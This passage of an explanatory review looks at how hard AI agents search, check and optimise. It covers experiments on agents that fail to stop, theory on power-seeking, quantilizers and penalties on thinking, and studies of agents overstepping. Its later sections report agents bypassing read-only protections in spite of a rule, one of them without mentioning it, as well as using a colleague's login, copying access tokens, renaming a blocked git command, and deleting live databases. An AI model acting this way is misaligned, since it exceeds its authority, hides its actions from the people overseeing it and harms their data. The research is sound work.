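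The models rarely acted on their own judgements that search results were useless. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284, and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. On the other questions, they nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions, which left the question unanswered. They could often have answered from memory. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of those 284 questions.

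Mistaken beliefs only partly explain why the agents kept searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it continued, but Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. Such estimates are weak evidence, since a model's reported probabilities may have little to do with what drives its behaviour. Still, the agents' judgements were sound and their beliefs erred in different directions, yet nearly all of them kept searching, so the main fault seems to be in how they turn evidence into action.

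Unrelated paragraphs are easy to spot. When the researchers used misleading paragraphs on the right topic, the open models judged 84% to 97% of them useless. On 2% to 23% of questions, the models answered after five such judgements. Agents may respond better to a tool that reports its own errors. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that in one of three agent frameworks, the agent tried a different tool after 68% of such errors. In the other two, the agent most often finished without calling another tool.

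### Separating evidence from time

Long runs of useless results come late in a search, so an agent that stops after one may be responding to the results or only to the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. For example, among cases in which an agent had seen five results, they compared those where it had judged all five useless with those where it had judged the latest useless but an earlier one useful, so that its current run of useless results was shorter. The time-matched contrast is how often the agent answers in the first group minus how often it answers in the second.

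An agent that counts useless results scores above zero. An agent that always stops at the sixth action, or waits for the deadline, scores zero because the measure compares cases at the same step. A negative score means that the agent answers more readily if it found something useful earlier. That can be sensible, but it doesn't show that useless results make the agent stop. The researchers checked the measure on simulated agents with known rules. An agent that stopped by the clock scored 0, and one that stopped after five useless results scored +0.38. The four Qwen and Llama models scored between −0.11 and −0.02, and scored similarly on 300 new questions.

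### Telling the agent when to stop

It was somewhat reasonable for the agents to keep searching, because their instructions didn't include the limit of eight actions or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The researchers tried adding this and other information to the prompt. Success in this table is averaged over all six patterns of failure and recovery.

| Change | Qwen3-8B success | Qwen3-8B contrast | Qwen3-32B success | Qwen3-32B contrast |
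|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | −0.06 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 42.3% | −0.32 | 51.7% | +0.01 |
| Permission and the budget | 46.4% | −0.20 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| Permission, the budget and a price per search | 45.8% | −0.19 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| Permission and a rule to stop after five useless results | 43.9% | −0.18 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| No new information, but the harness enforces the rule | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% | +0.33 |

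Permission made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often at the wrong time. When the tool would recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of the questions before seeing a real result.

When the three smaller models knew their budget, they tended to wait for the deadline. With a failing tool, 51% to 79% of their answers came at the eighth and last action. Given sixteen actions, they typically waited for the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls without succeeding more often. Waiting is reasonable if searches carry no penalty, but a penalty should change that. The researchers told the agents that a correct answer earned 1 point and each search lost 0.05. In the example at the start of this section, a search after five useless results has a 1-in-66 chance of helping, so it is worth less than 0.02 points and the agent should stop. The smaller models still mostly waited for the last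 action.

Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and only for some models. The researchers also showed the three smaller models a running count of their useless results at every step, in case the models were losing track, but these models' contrasts remained negative.

These results also show why the success rate can't reveal what an agent is responding to. An agent that stops after a set amount of searching, whatever it has found, can still do very well if that amount suits the task. Qwen3-32B did slightly better with a stated budget than under the enforced rule, even though its contrast was zero. But when the researchers doubled the budget with a failing tool, the model made 46% more calls for no gain if it had been told the budget, and no more calls under the enforced rule. Claude Haiku 4.5, when told the price of a search, answered almost every question whatever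 the evidence and got 66% right, compared with 61% under the enforced rule and 52% with no change. Better handling of badly formatted replies may account for part of that lead.

### Letting the harness decide

Under the enforced rule, the harness prompts the agent for its judgement after each result. After five useless results in a row, it blocks further searches and allows only a final answer. The rule guarantees a positive contrast, so it should be judged by its effect on success. When the tool failed throughout, the success rate rose from 0% to 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 1% to 15% for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 5.

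Zhang and colleagues also ran the rule on random judgements, with the same share of "useless" judgements as the agent's own. The smaller models' real judgements beat the random ones by 1 to 3 percentage points over all six patterns, so the timing of "useless" judgements matters as well as their frequency. On HotpotQA, a crude program that checked whether a result shared words with the question did about as well as the agents' own judgements.

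Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without any prompting, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. The researchers had not saved most of its judgements, so they used a version of the contrast based on when the tool failed, on which it scored +0.12. With a failing tool, it answered 69 of 100 questions unaided. But the unaided agent used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule stepped in. The sample is small, and it leaves open whether stronger models will close the gap on their own.

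With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions when the tool failed throughout, up from 11% with the mode off. But when the tool was going to recover after two failures, the model answered 47% of the questions before seeing a real result.

The limit of five does not suit every tool. The researchers chose it for tools that recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five, the rule stopped Qwen3-8B slightly too early, and its success rate fell from 41% to 20%.

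### Searching past the answer

Agents also search too much when their tools work. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents it looks up. Before each search by the agent Search-R1, Luo had a model answer the question from the text found so far, without showing that answer to the agent. Of 523 searches on 200 questions, 143 (27.3%) came when this answer was already correct. The extra searching was merely wasted on 60 questions, while on 10 others the agent went on to give a wrong answer.

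Like the earlier figures for redundant reasoning, the 27.3% depends on hindsight, and a search that confirms an uncertain answer may still be useful. Someone with the answer key could have removed 25% of the searches without changing the final score. A stopping model that Luo trained removed only 3.7% of searches in a later test, and 27 of its 69 early stops came while the available answer was still wrong.

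An agent can also search in the wrong places even when it already has the information to do better. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so the agents had to learn by trial what each one did. Between tasks, the benchmark rotated seven of the names among their tools.

Suppose A used to read files, B told the time and C tested the network. An agent that needs to read a file calls A, which now tests the network. The agent's notes list network testing under C, so C must now do something else and is worth trying next. C now tells the time, which B used to do, so the agent tries B and finds that it reads files. With seven names in the cycle, this method takes at most six extra calls, and an average of 4.25 per task if the agent's notes are complete. Trying the other names at random takes about 14 extra calls to find one tool.

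Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times the 4.25 extra actions, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.4 to 8.9 times that baseline. Part of the excess comes from incomplete notes, since both models had tried only about three-quarters of the tools after the first task. A second measure allows for this by covering only cases where the notes pointed to the next name. In those cases, Gemini called that name within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a random choice among the names it knew. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time at high effort and 14.0% at low effort, slightly more often than chance.

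Claude Sonnet 5 completed all five tasks in every run at high effort, compared with 60% of runs at low effort. Toh and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer repeated searches, since the model followed the trail no more often at high effort. Real software updates seldom rename tools in a cycle, so the test is evidence of how agents use what they know, but not of how often this problem occurs.

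### Stopping at the first acceptable option

Other agents stop too soon. *HALT* (2026) tested a method that stops a search once the evidence appears to cover the whole question. The method shortened the searches of a model with 3 billion parameters, but a model with 7 billion often stopped before the evidence appeared complete. It did so 51%, 64% and 79% of the time on three sets of questions. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a research agent tended to accept the first defensible explanation after one shallow pass. Rewording its instructions changed where it started but not when it stopped. It searched for longer only when an outside program blocked it from finishing.

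Stopping early is especially risky when somebody else decides what the agent sees first. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces in which exactly one product best met each request. Across five model families, agents bought that product 78.6% of the time in neutral marketplaces. When the marketplaces used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement and fees that appear late, the figure fell to 17.3%.

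In one test, the researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Early stopping can't fully explain the change, because agents had already found the product in most runs before it moved. The placement also seems to have changed how they compared it with the others.

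Evidence of early stopping is clearer in larger shops. In a neutral shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the best product in 90% of runs. When the shop used the sales techniques, the model failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying something acceptable. This is satisficing, which works well when the first options are a fair sample, but here the shop had chosen which products appeared first.

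Advice in the prompt to search broadly and verify before buying raised success in the large shops from 0% to only 13.3%. Li and colleagues then had the agent write down the user's criteria before browsing and gave it a tool to justify, before buying, that it had searched enough. Success rose to 80% with both changes and to 66.7% with the tool alone. The advice had lengthened the runs nearly as much as these changes did, so the gain came mostly from how the agent used the extra effort.

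The order in which an agent sees options can affect its choice even without a ranked storefront. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where sellers send offers to buying agents, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. In those conditions, a seller could gain more by replying quickly than by offering a better deal. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position strongly affected agents' choices even when they received the whole product list as data. Telling them to ignore position made no significant difference.

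### What a stopping rule must respond to

A failed step may call for another try, a different approach or a request for help. To test whether coding agents can tell which is needed, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added obstacles to solvable programming repairs. Some obstacles cleared after one or two retries. Others, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change, needed a person to remove them. An agent therefore has to keep trying after the first error, in case a retry works, without wasting its whole budget on a locked folder.

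For each lasting obstacle, the researchers defined the evidence an agent would need to conclude that it was stuck. With the locked folder, this could be a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the permissions. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, encountered this evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs used all 80 steps.

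Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut that 34% to 6.7%. This is a much clearer change than most of the prompts produced in the search experiments, perhaps because the tool made stopping an acceptable way to finish. The tool didn't work for every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 20% of the runs that needed it, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave up nine times on a fault that another retry would have cleared.

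A stopping rule has to account for the current run of useless results, the chance that the source will recover, what the agent hasn't examined, who chose what it saw first, and the resources the next step would use. A success rate doesn't separate these factors from the model's memory or from how well the deadline or the order of the list happens to suit the task. To find out what makes an agent stop, researchers have to vary the evidence at a fixed step, then hold the evidence constant and change the deadline or the order of the list.

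## Why too much effort might cause harm: the theoretical arguments

An agent that keeps searching after it has stopped learning anything wastes its budget, but too much effort may also do worse harm. According to an argument that predates language-model agents, an idealised agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility may keep working after it has achieved a harmless goal, and take other people's resources to do so.

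### Why a modest goal could demand unlimited effort

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose utility depends only on winning chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Because its utility function doesn't penalize breaking into computers or robbing banks, the robot has a reason to do both.

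Chess is an open-ended goal, since there is always another game to win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to goals with a limit. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. It can then keep running more tests, acquiring more resources to do so. Each test is worth far less than the last, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. A summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published by the technology think tank IEET, quotes a similar case in which an agent told to make a million paperclips keeps making more because its count could be wrong.

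Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, gives the example of the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still raise that probability slightly by fetching more water, in case there is a leak, so even this seemingly limited goal gives it a reason to keep working.

These cases share four premises:

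1. An agent can never be completely certain that it has met its goal, because its evidence could be mistaken.
2. Some further check or safeguard would make failure a little less likely.
3. The extra effort loses the agent nothing that it values, and it has no better use for the resources.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, however small the advantage.

An agent that fits this description never stops. If it runs out of resources, it has a reason to get more.

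The argument does not assume that machines will want power as people do. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That is a fair reply to stories about rebellious robots, but the broom example does not depend on ambition. Soares also calls the concern that machines will develop a human hunger for power misplaced.

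Another check doesn't always help, because, as Bostrom notes, information has no value if it can't affect any decision. Recounting the paperclips is worthwhile only if the agent would make another one if it found 31. More measurement also can't resolve some doubts. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about Bostrom's example, points out that after a few photographs the agent's main uncertainty would be whether these objects are what the user meant by paperclips. Asking the user would resolve more of that doubt than using a better camera.

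One fix is to set a lower target, such as a 95% chance of having made the paperclips. The agent doesn't have to prove that it is 95% sure, which might restart the checking, because its program can halt when its estimate passes 95%. However, commenters on the same post doubt that an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the halting rule. If its estimate is still below 95%, becoming a maximiser is a good way to raise it. Bostrom worries instead that the agent might reach 95% by a method no human would have chosen.

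A short deadline is another partial remedy because it leaves little time for investments in infrastructure to pay off, but it doesn't protect against harmful actions that work quickly.

### What happens when checks have a price

The premise that effort uses no resources is the one most obviously false for today's agents. Every token and tool call takes money and time, and using even a tiny amount of either changes the result.

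Suppose a successful task is worth 1 and the agent assigns a probability of 0.001 to having failed. Each check takes effort worth 0.00001 and halves that probability by finding and repairing half of the remaining failures. The first check reduces the probability by 0.0005, which is worth 50 times the effort. The sixth reduces it by about 0.000016 and is still worthwhile. The seventh would reduce it by about 0.000008, which is less than the effort is worth, so the agent should stop after six.

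If the stakes are 1,000 times higher, sixteen checks are worthwhile. That is only ten more than before, because each check halves the doubt and ten halvings reduce it about a thousandfold. The result is the same if each check instead takes a thousandth of the effort, since only the ratio of the stakes to the effort per check matters.

This reassuring result depends on how fast the doubt falls:

| How doubt falls | Worthwhile checks at ordinary stakes | Worthwhile checks at 1,000 times the stakes |
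|---|---|---|
| Each check halves it | 6 | 16 |
| To a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its starting value | 9 | 315 |
| Each check removes 0.5% of what remains | 0 | 1,240 |

When checks are weak, the agent skips them on ordinary tasks and makes a great many on important ones. Hay and colleagues proved that, unless checks carry no penalty, the best policy's average number of checks can't exceed the value of certainty divided by the penalty for each check. This limit is 100 at ordinary stakes and 100,000 at the higher ones.

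The halving also assumes that each check can catch errors the others missed. Running the same test six times on the same output mostly repeats the first result. An agent that overlooks this will stop after six runs with far too much confidence. If it recognizes the problem, it will stop sooner or look for a different kind of evidence, which can mean acquiring resources such as a second camera or access to somebody else's records.

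A price also matters only if the agent responds to it, but the smaller models in Zhang and colleagues' search experiments mostly ignored a stated price per search. They were not weighing tiny chances of success against that price, so the theoretical argument doesn't explain their behaviour.

### From keeping options open to seeking power

The paperclip argument deals with one goal at a time. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes to study optimal behaviour across many possible goals.

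Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it could stay. Each of the three outcomes permanently gives a different reward. If the rewards are assigned at random, shutdown has the highest reward only a third of the time. With 99 places in the room, this falls to 1%. Under most reward assignments, the agent therefore does better by staying on, even though none of them includes a reward for survival itself.

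Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has a power of 1/2, because it must accept whatever reward that state has. An agent that can choose between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions.

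The proof covers optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments. It supports the claim about shutdown much better than the claim about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems don't address how long an agent should think or how often it should check.

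Keeping options open can even make an agent more careful. In another of their examples, an agent moves through a room with a vase in it. For most reward functions, the best policy avoids immediately breaking the vase, because a broken vase leaves fewer possible futures. The same reasoning would favour keeping an old credentials file over deleting it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results of this kind are much too weak to support the warnings about AI that rely on them. One of his objections is that agents have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with such values loses something by taking resources, so the premise that it loses nothing through extra effort is false. Thorstad adds that wanting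 some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity.

He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so the danger would be easy to remove. But if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument has the same weakness.

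This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from the count alone. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that modern language models understand human values too well to misread a goal. His evidence includes a chat in which GPT-4o rejected a plan to give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. A correct answer about an absurd plan is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in the middle of a long task.

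The counting argument can also apply to agents that settle for a good outcome instead of the best one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to other ways of making decisions, including choosing at random among the top-scoring outcomes. If most of those outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, the one it picks probably will too.

### How searching harder can select harmful plans

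Effort can also cause harm even if the agent has no drive to acquire resources. An agent that considers more plans has more chances to find one that scores well for the wrong reason. Russell, whom Soares quotes, notes that an optimiser will often set variables left out of its objective to extreme values.

The simplest form of search is best-of-n, in which an agent draws n candidate plans from its usual behaviour (the base policy) and carries out the one with the highest score. A plan's unintended harm is the harm its score leaves out. The chosen plan is one of the n, so its unintended harm can't exceed their total. That total is on average n times the unintended harm of a single plan drawn from the base policy, so best-of-n can raise the expected unintended harm by at most a factor of n.

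The danger of extra effort depends on whether harmful plans tend to score well. Suppose an agent samples plans from its base policy, and one in 10,000 causes a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm of a single plan is then 0.1. If disastrous plans always score highest, an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans will choose a disastrous one about 1% of the time, which raises the expected harm to almost 10. If harm is unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at 0.1 however many plans the agent considers. If the score penalises harm, more search makes the agent safer.

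Searching through more plans can do harm even if the score used to choose among them is usually right. Suppose the plans' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds random error with the same standard deviation. One plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it gets the highest score although its true value is −10.

| Plans considered | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average true value of the choice |
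|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −5.48 |

Searching more plans improves the choice at first, then makes it much worse, while the winning plan's score keeps rising. A developer who runs 50 tests with ten plans each has a 61% chance of never seeing the flaw.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody optimises for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the problem and says that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. In the mildest form, random error makes the winning plan look better than it is. In the most serious, another agent, or part of the system's own search, exploits the measure. That form is especially hard to detect when the system isn't yet optimising strongly.

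Recent experiments with language models show parts of this pattern. In trial runs by Li, Huang and colleagues, picking the highest-scoring of five actions made the small model worse at Plancraft, but poor scoring could explain that without any exploitation. Tests by Sun and colleagues match the pattern more closely. Extra effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on software repairs only while the model could look up the official fixes, so the higher score did not mean that it had become better at repairs.

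### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with an agent told to win money on the stock market, a goal that gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash. Taylor's alternative, presented in 2016, is a quantilizer, an agent that ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, with the same relative odds as in the base policy.

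With q at 0.1, the agent picks from the top 10% of actions. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the expected unintended harm is at most ten times as high. In general, the limit is a factor of 1/q. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where a random choice is probably safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

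The limit is useful only if the base policy rarely does harm. *When to use quantilization* explains that human behaviour might be a suitable base because people who forget to penalise a mistake in a reward function presumably don't often make that mistake themselves. If the base policy causes large losses, or if nobody knows how large its losses are, a factor of ten may be far too much. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty, since someone has to estimate the expected harm and choose an acceptable risk.

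Both limits apply to a single choice and can multiply over a task. An agent that picks the best of four actions at each of ten steps can make a particular harmful sequence up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. An agent that drafts four complete plans and picks the best can make it at most four times as likely. These figures assume that the agent carries out only the option it picks. If it has to try every candidate on real files to score them, the side effects of all the candidates add up. Longer reasoning has no comparable limit, because a model that revises one plan for an hour isn't drawing separate plans from a fixed distribution.

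### Making thought costly

Designers could give the agent a reason to limit its own search, rather than imposing a limit on it. Kinniment's essay *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests including a penalty for thinking in an agent's utility function. The suggestion applies to embedded agents, whose thinking takes place in the world they act on, for example on a computer chip, so their utility function can refer to their own computation.

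Kinniment compares the agent's search to a slot machine that prints tickets, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The player pays c for each ticket and can cash in only the best one. If the best so far is worth b, another ticket adds (1 − b)²/2 on average, so the player should stop once b exceeds 1 − √(2c). If tickets are free, the player should keep going until one is worth exactly 1. When the tickets stand for plans, the rule gives:

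| Cost of considering a plan | Lowest score the agent accepts | Plans considered on average | Score minus search costs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.98 |

The agent still maximises expected utility, but it does so by satisficing. In this simple case, it also behaves exactly like a quantilizer. An agent that takes the first plan scoring above 0.80 chooses at random from the top 20% of plans, so its search can raise the expected unintended harm by at most a factor of five. The fraction of plans it chooses from, q, is determined by how much utility the agent loses by thinking longer.

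An agent may be able to avoid the penalty for thinking by starting another program to do the thinking, or by building a successor whose utility function doesn't include the penalty. Soares describes a similar loophole in which an agent suspends itself as ordered while a child agent carries on with the task. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* proposes penalizing the agent for everything its creations do on its behalf. Kinniment thinks this would be hard to specify, because the agent should be penalized for thinking it delegates but not for all the thinking people will ever do.

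Reducing the cost of computation has the same effect, even without a loophole. If the agent in the table reduces the cost of considering a plan from 0.02 to 0.0002, it gains 0.18 on each decision, or 180 over a thousand decisions. It therefore has a good reason to find cheaper chips, better algorithms or somebody else's servers. It then considers 50 plans instead of five, and its search can multiply unintended harm by up to 50 instead of up to five. Omohundro predicts that agents will seek this kind of efficiency, since they make an improvement once and benefit from it for as long as they operate.

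Kinniment replies that even an imperfect cost offers some protection. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan is less likely to look for an escape from the cost than one that examines every possibility. But once an agent escapes, it maximises without restraint again. If the chance of escape is 1% at each step, the chance that the agent has escaped is 63% after 100 steps and 99% after 500. A small escape also makes the next one more likely, so behaviour could change suddenly. Kinniment calls these arguments rough and exploratory, and they leave open whether real agents would follow this pattern.

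Penalizing computation may also discourage the wrong activities. It is hard to penalize the computation used to make a decision without also penalizing the computation used to carry it out, so the agent will favour simple plans. For example, deleting every old-looking file takes fewer steps than first checking each one for live credentials, and the penalty discourages those extra steps whether or not they protect anyone.

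### Counting the wrong losses

A penalty per token accounts for only one of the losses that effort can cause. Suppose deleting a file gains the user 3 but has a 5% chance of losing someone else 100. Deleting it without checking is worth 3 − 5 = −2 on average, so an agent that counts everyone's losses would leave the file alone, which is worth 0. If a check can reveal whether the file matters, the agent can delete it in the 95% of cases where that is safe. The check is then worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, minus any loss the check itself causes.

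An agent that ignores the other person's loss values deletion at 3 whatever the check reveals. The check is worthless to it because no result could change its choice. It therefore saves the effort of checking and deletes the file, which leaves everyone worse off by 2 on average.

An agent can also check too much because it ignores the costs to other people. In the earlier example, each check halves the doubt and costs 0.00001. Suppose each check also slows down a shared server, which costs the server's other users 0.0001. Only the first three checks are then worthwhile, but an agent that counts only its own costs will still run six. The last three add about 0.0001 to the task's value and cost the other users 0.0003.

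In both cases, the agent spends the right amount of effort for the losses it counts. This differs from miscalibration, in which an agent values the outcomes correctly but stops too early or too late. The two faults can look identical in a log, because an agent may skip a check through haste or because no result would have mattered to it. Changing how much effort a check takes can help separate them. If the agent still skips a check that takes no effort, it was not skipping the check to save effort. If the agent starts checking when the file belongs to the user instead of a stranger, with the odds and the size of the loss unchanged, it is giving the stranger's loss too little weight. At a higher effort setting, that agent would have more computation to spend but would still underweight the stranger's loss.

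## Unrequested side effects: what the experiments show

Qu and colleagues cite two accidents in which coding agents destroyed real data. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased a company's live database and its backup. We can't tell from a news report of such an accident whether the agent worked too hard, thought too little or misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Researchers have since measured how often agents overstep, and a few have changed the effort setting while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

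### How often agents overstep

The folder with .env.old comes from a benchmark by Qu and colleagues, who set traps in 500 ordinary tasks. They counted both unauthorised changes and unauthorised reads of sensitive files as overstepping. They kept a task only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted aggressive one. They then tested four coding agents with various underlying models in about 7,500 runs.

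In a smaller set of 76 tasks, each prompt had two versions, one with a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do and one without. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the paragraph, but did so on 17.1% of tasks without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the paragraph and 15.8% without it.

So these agents mostly keep to limits that the user writes down. The paragraph's general effect is less certain, because the researchers picked the 76 tasks by hand. When they also varied four other features of the tasks, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

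The choice of harness made a larger difference. On the 500 tasks, three models overstepped at these rates:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks the user before continuing, while the other three are more permissive. It also completed slightly more tasks than they did, so it didn't avoid side effects by doing less. The rates may be a little high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the scoring program had flagged were fine, though all of these errors came from one type of task.

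A follow-up study, *SNARE*, makes the ask-first harness look much less safe. It tested four harnesses with five models and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. OpenHands running GLM-5 had the highest rate, 57.2%. The two studies used different tasks, and *SNARE* also counted any file that the agent added or deleted without being asked. It still found that the harness explained more of the variation in rates (56%) than the model did (21%), with particular combinations of the two explaining the rest. Its overall rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because the method deliberately sent more runs to the kinds of task that had already produced overeager behaviour.

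In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They turned these into 286 tasks, extending beyond programming to areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. For each task, they listed what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing, and which actions were not allowed. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts a question there from the user's account.

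Across 6,864 runs with four recent models and three harnesses, agents took a forbidden action 19.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best combination of harness and effort setting to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Agents that finished the task overstepped just as often (19.1%), so a completed task is no sign that the agent stayed within its authority. Every task was based on a case in which an agent had already gone wrong, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised.

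Users' reports can't establish how often agents cause unrequested side effects in everyday use. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described an agent mishandling a task, including by exceeding its authority. But people post about failures that annoy or alarm them, and they can't report failures they don't notice. When the researchers showed 73 experienced users examples of agents mishandling tasks, the failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to spot.

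### Continuing real coding sessions

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. So Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real coding sessions in a public collection. They cut each session partway through and had another model play the user and simulate the results of tool calls for up to three more exchanges. Each continuation led the agent into one of three situations, which made 900 audits across three models. A model acting as judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and no agent said outright that it was being tested.

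On a scale from 1 to 10, average overeagerness was 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra. About seven in ten audits got the lowest possible score. The averages conceal large differences between situations:

| Situation | What counted as overstepping | Share of audits, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Editing files | 6% to 31% |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is lying nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
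| The file the agent needs to edit is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87% to 94% |

The rate for the colleague's login may be too low, since in some audits the agent never came across the login. The rate for questions includes edits to comments and documentation, which a human checker didn't consider overstepping.

The read-only file is the most revealing case, because an agent could reasonably take the error for a broken permission that needed repair. Lim and Neo reran those audits with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped getting around the protection completely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it."

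Even without a written rule, an agent may recognize that a barrier is deliberate. In one audit, Terra tried to change a file's permissions and failed, then found that somebody had marked the file as unchangeable. It removed the mark, edited the file and continued for about sixty more messages without mentioning what it had done.

### What the developers report

Developers have access to much more agent activity than outside researchers do, and they describe some of it in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Lim and Neo quote several. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 got past a block on the command "git" by giving the command another name. Moonshot says in its launch article that Kimi K3 can be excessively proactive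 when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request. The company suspects that training on long tasks is the cause.

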